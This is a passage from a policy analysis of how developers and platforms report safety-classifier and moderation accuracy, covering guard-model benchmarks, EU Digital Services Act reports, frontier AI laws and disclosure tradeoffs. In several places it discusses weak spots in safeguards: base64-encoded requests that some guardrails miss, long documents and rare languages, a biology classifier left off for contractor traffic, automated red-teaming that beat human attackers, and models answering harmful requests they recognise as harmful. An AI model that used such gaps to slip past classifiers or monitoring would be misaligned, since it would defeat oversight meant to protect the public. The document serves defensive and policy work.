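| Self-assessment, by Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) | Priority for human review | Set for 1% false positives | Not its subject |
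| Fable 5.1 system card, by Anthropic (September 2026) | Kind of cyber request | Wider safety margin than for Opus 5 | Harmful requests, languages, long inputs and much else |
| Moderation service, by OpenAI (June 2026) | 13 harm categories, text only | Not stated | Not its subject |
| Gemini probes, by Kramár and colleagues (January 2026) | Length, number of turns, type of attack | One for all inputs | Not its subject |
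| gpt-oss-safeguard, by OpenAI (October 2025) | Test set | None, because it outputs a verdict | 14 languages, harm categories, jailbreaks |

Neither of the two OpenAI documents in the table gives sample sizes. The gpt-oss-safeguard report says that one difference of 0.1 points isn't statistically significant, but readers can't work out which of the larger differences are.

OpenAI's internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard is also hard to interpret, because the model receives several policies at once and OpenAI doesn't say how many. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference label for every policy. The larger version got 46.3% right, compared with 52.2% for a classifier that OpenAI uses internally. If errors on different policies were independent, 46.3% would mean an accuracy of about 86% per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten.

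OpenAI's document on its moderation service gives a score for each harm category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The score is AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. Like precision, AUPRC depends on the share of test examples that are harmful, and a classifier that guesses at random gets a score about equal to that share. OpenAI doesn't give the share for each category. The score for threatening harassment may be lower because the service is worse at detecting it, or because the test contained fewer examples of it.

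Customers of the service also get a yes-or-no flag for each category. The document doesn't give the thresholds behind these flags, so customers can't use it to work out what share of harmful messages the flags would catch.

The service accepts images for six of the categories, including violence and self-harm, but all 13 scores are for text. OpenAI says its latest update improved accuracy across forty languages but gives no figure for any of them. The evaluations date from September 2024, almost two years before the document came out. OpenAI's later card for its classifier of child abuse images is more informative because it breaks results down by age, race and sex.

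Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish very different amounts about similar classifiers. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that the two companies independently arrived at much the same design, a probe that uses little compute, backed by a stronger classifier. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how each probe handles long prompts. For its production system, Anthropic highlights about 1% extra compute and a low refusal rate on harmless queries, with short and long queries pooled. The DeepMind figures come from prepared test sets, so they may not match the error rates of any particular Gemini product.

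### Testing the model instead of the classifier

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing with a given input. A classifier test checks whether the input was flagged correctly. The results can differ because a model may refuse a harmful request the classifier missed, or answer one the classifier would have caught.

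A language model can correctly identify a request as harmful and still answer it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large did it more than 50% of the time. Newer models may be more consistent.

The Fable 5.1 system card reports results for both the model and its classifiers. For its standard tests of harmful requests, Anthropic used Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, so those results describe the model's own behavior. The classifier results are in the cybersecurity chapter. The sections on multilingual performance and long context measure the model's capabilities, and the table of contents lists no section on classifier results by language or length.

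Only two of the ten tables in the gpt-oss-safeguard report measure classification. The others test the model as a chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against but can't prevent, because anyone can download the model. One of these chatbot tables gives scores on exam questions translated into 14 languages. At the highest reasoning effort, the larger version scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. The table leaves out English, so it doesn't show how much lower the model scores in other languages than in English.

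OpenAI warns that these scores "do not directly assess performance during content classification with a provided policy". Results from UbuntuGuard, the test on African languages described earlier, support this warning. On the exam questions, the larger version beat the smaller one by about 9 points in Swahili and 8 in Yoruba, but it did far worse than the smaller one on UbuntuGuard when both the policy and the conversation were in an African language. UbuntuGuard pools ten languages, so the result for Swahili alone could be different. Still, a company that chose between the versions by exam score would probably have picked the worse classifier for African languages.

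Some outside tests measure the model and its safeguards together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often models refuse harmful requests with how often they answer harmless ones. The testers reach proprietary models through the developer's service, where either the model or a classifier can block a request. They run open-weight models, which anyone can download, without a classifier.

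This setup is a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker could get, which is its purpose. But the index can't measure how good a developer's classifier is. It may also overstate the risk of an open-weight model that a company plans to run behind a guard model.

### When the reference is another classifier

In self-assessment, the system follows each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

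Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%, so it must have flagged fewer than 78% of the lower-priority ones. The stronger classifier was a prompted language model, so these percentages measure agreement between two automated systems and equal recall only if the stronger classifier is always right.

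An invented example shows how far agreement and recall can differ. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 100 conversations, of which 80 are harmful, and misses another 40 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 78 of those 100. At worst, the 78 include all 20 harmless ones, and self-assessment also misses the other 40 harmful conversations. Its recall is then 58 of 120, or 48%. At best, all 78 are harmful and it also catches the other 40, for a recall of 98%.

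The false positive rate has the same problem. If self-assessment correctly flags a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, this counts as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so some of its apparent false positives could well be correct.

The comparison is still useful for its main purpose, finding out whether a method that is cheaper to run can catch most of what a more expensive one catches. It's much less useful for judging performance in a single regime, such as one language. If the stronger classifier misses most of the harmful conversations in Tamil, the calculation leaves them out, and self-assessment could score well in Tamil while missing them too. Human labels for a sample of conversations in each language would reveal this.

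### What the figures leave out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an evaluation of automated offline monitoring, in an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. The appendix is part of a chapter on the risk that the models themselves misbehave, so the evaluation concerns a different task from screening customers' requests, and a good result on one wouldn't guarantee a good result on the other.

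The same report disclosed a failure that no classifier test would have detected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts.

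A classifier's protection therefore depends on coverage as well as recall:

share of harmful inputs caught = share that the classifier receives × recall on those inputs

A classifier with 95% recall catches 85.5% of harmful requests overall if a tenth of them arrive through a channel where it is off. A developer could report coverage for each product and type of customer without revealing how the classifier works, but attackers would also learn which channels to try.

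Developers leave some information out on purpose. Anthropic removed parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* from the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The public version does describe a test of Anthropic's biology classifiers. Anthropic had offered rewards to people who could get past them, and then compared the best human attempts with those of an automated system, using eight questions and three generations of classifier. The automated system did better than the best human in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and equally well in the other. It needed one or two days, while the human testing took weeks to months.

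This result suggests that any serious test should include automated attacks. But it compares two kinds of attacker without giving the classifiers' error rates or describing the successful attacks, so readers can't tell whether those attacks relied on long documents, rare languages or something else. Anthropic plans to publish more detail.

Published figures can also go out of date. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic noted that their effectiveness may change as attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

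### What outside comparisons tell a buyer

Anyone can download and test open guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and several public comparisons exist. Companies that want to use one of these models therefore don't have to rely on the developer's own figures.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by their average F1 on three text datasets. Artificial Analysis partnered on the comparison with NVIDIA, whose guard models are among those tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently.

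The three datasets have 7,232 prompts in total. ToxicChat supplies 70% of them and XSTest only 6%, but each dataset counts for a third of the average. The F1 scores also aren't comparable across datasets, because about 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic and 44% of the XSTest prompts are unsafe.

Buyers can learn more from the separate results for each dataset, which show recall and the share of harmless prompts that each model lets through. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, so its results are useful to companies worried about overblocking. None of the results would help a company that screens long documents. Artificial Analysis measured speed on a sample with a balanced range of prompt lengths, but it didn't publish accuracy by length. It lists multi-turn conversations, images, audio and video as priorities for future tests.

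GuardBench, an earlier benchmark, combines 40 datasets. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) criticizes it for lacking a common set of harm categories, which makes its results hard to combine. GuardBench's public leaderboard gives F1 separately for prompts in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. The table shows three of the 15 guard models on the leaderboard.

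| Guard model | Average | English prompts | German prompts | Italian prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 86.4 | 90.1 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 78.3 | 82.5 | 78.0 | 76.7 |
| MD-Judge | 74.3 | 86.1 | 68.3 | 66.4 |

Llama Guard 3 has a higher average score across languages than MD-Judge, but MD-Judge does better in English. A company with only English-speaking customers would choose the wrong model if it went by the average. The leaderboard still lists more detailed results as "coming soon". It covers only widely spoken European languages, so it can't help a company choose a guard model for Swahili or Tamil.

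Harsh and colleagues tested 14 guard models on 79,331 samples from four datasets and ranked them by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging harmless content. Their results table doesn't include false positive rates, but readers can calculate them from recall and precision.

| Guard model | Recall | Precision | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counts as unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
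| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counts as safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard came first, but it flagged almost half of the harmless samples. The team counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. If they had counted them as safe, the model would have come tenth. Its false positive rate would then have been about the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's, and its recall still nearly twice as high. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to be the better classifier on this data, but much of the published 59-point gap comes from counting "controversial" verdicts as unsafe.

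The false positive rates are less certain than the recall figures because charts in the same paper imply higher rates for every model except Qwen3Guard, for example 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The labels are a bigger problem. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments, supplies 73% of the harmful samples and all of the harmless ones. Its labels come from Perspective, an automated service that scores text for toxicity, and the team counted scores above 0.5 as harmful. Most of the measured recall is therefore agreement with another classifier, as with self-assessment. A guard model whose policy allows swearing would score worse for following that policy.

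Results also depend heavily on the cutoff for those labels. At a cutoff of 0.3, 90.6% of samples count as harmful, and Qwen3Guard's F1 is 0.82. At 0.7, only 24.5% do, and its F1 falls to 0.49, even though its recall rises from 71% to 92%. The top three models by recall stayed in the same order at every cutoff, so the choice of cutoff matters less to buyers who only want a ranking.

The results for each dataset show a weakness that the overall ranking doesn't. Qwen3Guard caught only 84 of the 154 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT dataset, while the next four models in the ranking caught all of them. The 95% confidence interval for its recall there is 47% to 62%, so chance can't explain the gap. But only 0.4% of the harmful samples come from StrongREJECT, so those 70 misses raised Qwen3Guard's overall miss rate by just 0.16 percentage points.

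Harsh and colleagues also report recall for eight harm categories. Average recall ranged from 78% for suicide and self-harm to 43% for threats. All the suicide and self-harm samples come from a dataset that people labeled, while Perspective scored many of the threats. Recall may be lower for threats because they are harder to detect or because their labels are less accurate.

The test uses only English prompts, so it doesn't show a buyer how the guard models handle other languages or a model's responses. The team doesn't report recall by length, although anyone with the samples could calculate it.

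*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* also found large differences by format. It tested specialized guardrails on the market, which recognized some well-known jailbreaks. But some caught almost nothing when the harmful question was in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and some missed harmful questions even in plain words. A buyer who looked only at results for well-known jailbreaks would have missed both problems. General-purpose language models did much better when simply asked whether a question was harmful.

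## What do laws and official standards already require?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language. In the first standardized reports, only two of the eight largest social media platforms covered all 24 languages, and the platforms' figures can't be compared. Laws on the most advanced AI models require developers to describe their safeguards, but not to break down classifier results by language or length.

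### The language rule in the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services of almost every kind, except those run by small companies, to report how they use automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by language.

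The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calls the term vague, and platforms at first interpreted it as they liked. In its *DSA Transparency Report* for one six-month period, X measured accuracy by the number of appeals against removals, and the number that succeeded, in each country. Successful appeals reveal some false positives, but they miss wrongful removals that nobody appealed and harmful posts that stayed online. The numbers also mixed classifiers' errors with those of human moderators.

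*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced reporting templates that all services must use. The European Commission (2025) explained that inconsistent practices had made earlier reports hard to compare. The first reports using the templates covered July to December 2025 and were due in late February 2026.

In the templates, services report accuracy, precision and recall as numbers between 0 and 1. They give these figures overall, for moderation on their own initiative, and for content that someone reported to them. Very large platforms also report them for each official language. Each classifier must have its own rows. Rows for text, images, audio and video are optional, and the accuracy section has no rows for length or subject.

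The instructions also cover content in more than one language. If a German video with English subtitles breaks the rules, platforms count it as German when the problem is in the audio, as English when it is in the subtitles, and as both when it is equally in both. If the problem is only in the images, platforms leave the video out of the language figures.

Services must explain in a free-text field how they calculated the numbers. They should also describe, "where possible", how errors vary between groups such as demographic categories. The false positive rate is listed only as an example of what services may include.

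The templates don't specify what sample to use. The instructions call for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but removed content alone isn't enough to calculate recall, which also depends on the harmful content that the classifier missed. A platform therefore has to sample other content and have someone label it, and it can choose how to do both.

### What the platforms reported

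*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' first reports using the new templates. The first three columns of numbers in the table are the platforms' own overall figures.

The last column is a calculation from those figures. If accuracy A, precision P and recall R all come from one sample, they determine how much of that sample broke the rules:

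share that broke the rules = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
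| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Rounding makes the implied shares approximate, and some platforms may have averaged over several classifiers. But the shares differ so much that the platforms almost certainly tested on very different kinds of content. Facebook's sample looks like ordinary posts, while TikTok's looks like videos already flagged as suspicious.

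TikTok's precision of 97.6% is therefore only slightly higher than the roughly 96% that a classifier would get by flagging everything in such a sample. TikTok's numbers also imply that its systems flagged at least 40% of the few harmless items in the sample. That false positive rate probably wouldn't hold for ordinary videos, but someone reading the three required numbers would not suspect it.

YouTube's 98.9% accuracy on user content means little, because a classifier that never flagged anything would match it. YouTube gave ranges instead of single values, so its exact numbers are uncertain. A recall of 0.15% is so low that YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way.

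Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same sample, because a classifier with 94% precision and 95% recall must be at least 89% accurate, whatever the mix of content. The figures may come from different samples, or be averages over several countries or systems.

The language figures are even less consistent. According to Trujillo and colleagues, the platforms did the following:

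| Platform | Breakdown of accuracy, precision and recall |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | All 24 official languages |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages |
| X | 7 languages |
| Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube | By country instead of language |
| Pinterest | None |

The entry for LinkedIn is uncertain, because another passage in the same study describes it as a breakdown by country. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content and used countries as a substitute. Pinterest probably gave no breakdown because its content is mostly visual.

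Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. Belgium has three official languages, so a Belgian figure could combine good results in French with bad ones in Dutch. A figure for Germany includes posts in Turkish and Arabic, but the templates don't require platforms to report how well their classifiers handle either language, because neither is an official EU language. The same is true of Swahili and Tamil, where the tests described earlier found some of the largest gaps.

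Comparisons between platforms are close to meaningless for now, because a low recall in Bulgarian on Facebook and a high one on X could reflect different samples. Comparisons between languages on a single platform are more promising, as long as the platform chose and labeled its samples the same way for each language. Even then, precision will be lower in languages where violations are rarer.

### Can outsiders check the figures?

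Platforms also have to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, but researchers can make only limited use of these records to check the reports. The DSA doesn't require platforms to record the language of the content they moderated, and *Trading nuance for scale?* lists this among the law's gaps. The records also contain no posts or videos, so nobody can relabel a sample.

The platforms' reports and the database often contradict each other on basic facts. LinkedIn reported taking 4.01 million actions on its own initiative for violations of its terms, but the database has 0.15 million. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it typically made them on the day the content appeared. If a platform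 is inconsistent about which decisions a classifier made, its accuracy figures for that classifier deserve some suspicion.

Zornetta (2026) considers the DSA's requirement for independent audits one of the law's most significant innovations, because platforms' claims about themselves have long been impossible to verify. An auditor with access to the test samples could check whether a 52% recall on Facebook and a 94% recall on TikTok are comparable.

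### Does the rule cover ChatGPT?

On August 31, 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses to minors, elections and public security.

The language breakdown applies only to very large platforms, not to very large search engines, so it isn't one of these duties. The templates mark the language rows "Only for VLOPs", meaning very large platforms, while the rows for monthly users apply to both. Article 42 makes the same distinction. OpenAI therefore has to report the overall accuracy of its automated moderation, as it did before the designation, but not the accuracy for individual languages such as Polish or Greek.

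It's also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT's search function, which is only part of the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to distinguish search from ChatGPT's other functions. They argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* reports that the Commission can investigate related systems and that Ireland's media regulator cooperates with it in supervising ChatGPT.

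OpenAI's existing reports show how little information a general duty to report accuracy can produce. For 2024, OpenAI wrote that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. It said the improvement was consistent across 98% of the languages it tested, and that ten languages, including Spanish and Polish, scored better with the new version than English had with the old one.

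The 42% improvement is a comparison with an older product, not an error rate, so a Polish speaker can't tell from it how many harmful messages the classifier misses. If the improvement is relative, the area could have risen from 0.40 to 0.57 or from 0.65 to 0.92. In that case, the old version scored at most 0.70, because the area can't exceed 1. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers both ChatGPT and its search function, but the numbers are in separate data files.

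DSA reports may also omit the classifiers that matter most for dangerous requests, because the reports concern the moderation of content that users provide. OpenAI's report for 2024 covers closed accounts, shared conversations and customized versions of ChatGPT that users publish. If a classifier blocks an answer about a pathogen and nothing happens to the account, that decision might not appear in the report.

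Researchers could obtain more information than the public reports contain. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation lets vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its countermeasures are adequate. These researchers could ask for classifier results by language or length, although the law doesn't specifically mention such results.

### Laws on frontier AI

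Article 55 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to test those models, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce the risks. The article doesn't mention safety classifiers. Developers must document their evaluation results and give them to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish them.

The act does require a breakdown for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their documentation has to state their accuracy for the specific groups of people they are meant to be used on. A chatbot's safety classifier doesn't normally count as high-risk.

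A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Under its chapter on safety and security, signatories can filter a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard, and their safeguards should withstand attempts to get around them. For each model, signatories send the AI Office a report that describes the safeguards and their limitations.

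A classifier's failure on long documents seems to be a limitation worth describing, but the code doesn't require a recall figure or a breakdown by length or language. The developer therefore decides how much detail to give, and the public gets at most a summary.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts more emphasis on publication. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, whenever they release a new frontier model, a report summarizing their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety. Developers must separately send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

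SB 53 also requires each report to list the languages the model supports and the types of output it can produce. The law doesn't require the developer to show that its safeguards work in those languages, so a company could list Tamil as a supported language without having tested its classifiers in Tamil.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 with agreed amendments, closely resembles California's SB 53. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither law specifies any breakdown of classifier results.

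These laws focus on catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, and let developers choose their safeguards. Some developers might not use a classifier, which is a reasonable argument against writing classifier metrics into the law. But regulators could still ask which kinds of input a safeguard fails on, whatever form it takes.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which covers AI systems in general. It recommends realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. It also permits, but does not recommend, reporting accuracy separately for different segments of the data, which could be languages or ranges of input length.

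The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) directly covers the kind of safeguard discussed here. The institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify the overall conclusion.

This approach makes it harder to use an average to conceal poor performance on some inputs. If the stated requirement is to stop a determined novice from getting help with a weapon, evidence from short English prompts alone doesn't show that the requirement is met. However, the principles are voluntary and don't list the kinds of input that developers should test.

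### Face recognition and medical devices

In other fields, regulators and standards bodies have more experience with results broken down by group. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs and reported error rates by sex, age and race or country of birth. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false negative rates differed much less.

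For many algorithms, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests the training data contributed to the gap. Some highly accurate algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives when searching a database for a match.

NIST has continued to publish demographic results for the algorithms that developers submit. Buyers can compare the algorithms because NIST runs every one on the same photographs and calculates the error rates itself. Nobody does this for the moderation systems in the DSA reports. Developers submit their algorithms to NIST voluntarily, so a common test doesn't necessarily require a law.

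The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on companies' own tests instead. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers of AI medical devices break down performance by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. The FDA can question a company about weak results before the device reaches the market, so its recommendations have more force than NIST's.

Much less of this information has reached the public. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public documents for 692 devices the FDA had authorized since 1995. The documents for only 3.6% of the devices gave the race or ethnicity of the patients tested, although the FDA had issued guidance on such data for medical devices in 2017. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a hospital relying on the public documents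 usually couldn't tell whether a device had been tested on patients like its own.

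## Should results by regime be published, and in what form?

Developers should test their classifiers on a short, fixed list of regimes and usually publish the results. The main exception is recall for classifiers that guard against dangers such as biological weapons, because revealing which inputs these classifiers tend to miss could help attackers before the developer has fixed the weakness.

### What publication would achieve

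A company that buys a classifier has to choose a threshold and decide which inputs people should review. An April 2026 article in Tech Policy Press describes how hard this is with tools that detect child sexual abuse material. Buyers usually can't find out how often a tool misses AI-generated images, or whether it works as well on video as on still images. According to the article, teams then choose bad thresholds, assign reviewers to the wrong material, and in the worst cases abandon the tools. A team that knew its classifier was weak on certain images could send those to human reviewers.

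The article relies on its authors' experience, not on a survey of buyers. Two of the five authors hold senior positions at ROOST, which makes a review tool. One of them, Vinay Rao, used to be head of safeguards at Anthropic.

Developers could instead give these results to customers privately, which would help existing customers but not people comparing products before they buy. Buyers can test open guard models themselves, but a small company would struggle to collect several hundred harmful examples in each language it serves.

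Publication also lets outsiders check whether a classifier treats people fairly. They can measure overblocking without the developer's help, as the tests of Claude Fable 5 showed, because they need only harmless questions. Misses are harder to study. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, so independent researchers could hardly have found that OpenAI's classifier missed more of the abuse images tagged as Black. The public knows about this gap because OpenAI published the figures.

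Developers who know about a weakness can also work on it. OpenAI reduced a bias in its moderation model by adding synthetic examples to the training data. Some examples insulted a group of people, and others used the same insult for a random object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier version's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

OpenAI didn't need to publish anything to do this, so the example supports measurement more than publication. Publication adds outside pressure and a public baseline. Rodriguez and colleagues say greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition. But under this pressure, a company may improve only the regimes in its published table. Testers can counter this by using fresh inputs and occasionally adding a regime that the developer didn't expect.

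### Objections to breaking results down

Some objections apply even if nobody outside the company sees the results. One is that a detailed breakdown takes a lot of work and, when the samples are small, produces apparent gaps in performance that aren't real. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that developers already prepare reports on their models under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. This objection is a good reason not to report 1,920 combinations of length, language, subject and modality, but a weak reason not to report six or eight regimes.

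Results also go out of date when a developer retrains the classifier. Anthropic warns that its cyber classifiers may change in response to feedback, and it replaced or retrained classifiers for Fable 5 twice in the model's first two months. A table from June could therefore have misled readers by August, as could a single average, but a version number and test date let readers notice when results are old. Most of the work in a test is collecting and labeling the inputs, which developers can reuse on each new version as long as they keep them out of the training data.

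Anthropic also describes classifiers as "one piece" of its safeguards, along with access controls, the model's safety training and offline monitoring. The model may still refuse a harmful request that the classifier misses, so low recall in one regime can look more alarming than it should.

The other safeguards help less if they fail on the same inputs as the classifier. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of harmful requests and the model alone would answer 10% of all harmful requests. If the two failures are unrelated, 2% of harmful requests get an answer. If the model's failures all occur on requests the classifier also misses, 10% do. This objection is therefore a reason to measure more, since developers can find out which case is closer to the truth by testing the whole system in each regime.

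Attackers may also find a route where the classifier is off, and high recall doesn't help there. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz comments on the gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers described earlier. He writes that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had found such a route rather than a clever prompt.

Finally, developers may publish only the regimes where their classifiers do well. A company could test 20 languages and publish the best five. McCaslin and colleagues describe similar practices in reports on AI models, such as comparing a new model with a competitor's outdated scores. This is a serious problem when developers make their own lists, but it affects averages at least as much, because a developer can raise an average by adding easy examples and readers can't tell. Developers have much less room to choose if someone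 else sets the list and they have to say which regimes they didn't test.

### Objections to publishing

Attackers could use a table of weak regimes to decide where to start. The April article argues that relying on secrecy alone does more harm than good, because attackers find weaknesses on their own. It recommends layered defenses, so that no single weakness is enough for an attack. This is a convincing argument against secrecy as the only defense, but it doesn't rule out keeping a weakness secret for a few months while the developer works on it.

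Security researchers have long debated the same question about software flaws. According to Anthropic, the security community believes responsible public disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government agrees in most cases. However, Anthropic is explaining why it lets Fable 5 look for software vulnerabilities, not arguing for publishing the weak spots of its own classifiers.

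The comparison with software is imperfect because a software maker can usually write a patch, and its customers can protect themselves by installing it. A weak regime may have no quick fix, since lowering the threshold for long documents would also block more harmless ones. And if a classifier misses Swahili requests about biological weapons, the possible victims of an attack can't use that knowledge to protect themselves.

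Attackers don't need published results to think of translating a request or putting it in a long document. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity includes a score for "discoverability". A technique gets the full score if it is already public or very easy to find, and zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. By this measure, publishing a classifier's low recall on long documents would add little danger, but publishing an obscure format that defeats it would add a lot.

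The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats the most severe safeguard weaknesses, such as those involving biological weapons or hacking, like software vulnerabilities. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer. For most other flaws, including ones that concern hate speech or manipulation, it decides case by case, considering, for example, whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products without giving attackers meaningful help.

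The policy covers flaws that Transluce discovers, but developers could apply the same distinction to their own results. They would publish a low recall for hate speech in Thai at once, but would send the same figure for a biological weapons classifier to an outside reviewer first. The 60-day limit may not suit every classifier, and Transluce makes an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially where no one can fix the flaw.

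Anthropic has disclosed where its coverage is weak while withholding the details an attacker would need, though for a different system. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, describes what Anthropic published about monitoring its own use of its models. The company listed the share of traffic it checks in each of five categories, which ranged from everything down to 0.02%. It left simple ways of disabling the monitoring out of the public version so that they wouldn't end up in search indexes or training data. The published rates were useful to outsiders such as the blogger, who points out that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic of which it checked only 0.2%.

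Companies also fear criticism and lawsuits. Rodriguez and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, lead author of the original model card proposal, call this fear a major obstacle. They answer that hiding a gap doesn't remove it, and that nobody can compare systems if developers don't publish their gaps.

That may be true, but it doesn't change the incentives of a single company. The first developer to publish a poor figure looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor's classifier is weaker. The April article, which Mitchell also co-wrote, acknowledges this and argues that if everyone waits, nobody publishes. Competition can solve the problem where buyers can choose among many similar products, as with general AI models, but it can't do much for classifiers of new child abuse images, because fewer than five are commercially available. A rule that applied to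 all developers at once would remove the penalty for publishing first.

Fear of lawsuits could also discourage companies from running these tests, because courts can force them to hand over internal documents. A company might prefer not to know its classifier's recall in Hindi, for example. Requiring companies to run the tests would solve this problem, but confidential reporting would not.

Publishing results by regime could also lead to unfair comparisons between developers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a public record of failures by AI agents, warns that it could invite unsupported comparisons between vendors. The registry can't support rankings because public accounts of incidents don't show how much people used each system. Results by regime would have a similar problem if each developer used its own test set, as platforms do in their reports under the Digital Services Act.

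### Existing proposals

*STREAM* is the most detailed recent checklist. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Among other things, a developer should report:

- the exact version of the model and which safeguards were active
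- the number of test items and how the developer graded them
- whether the developer compared an automated grader with human graders
- the uncertainty of the results and the number of runs
- what findings would prove the conclusions wrong

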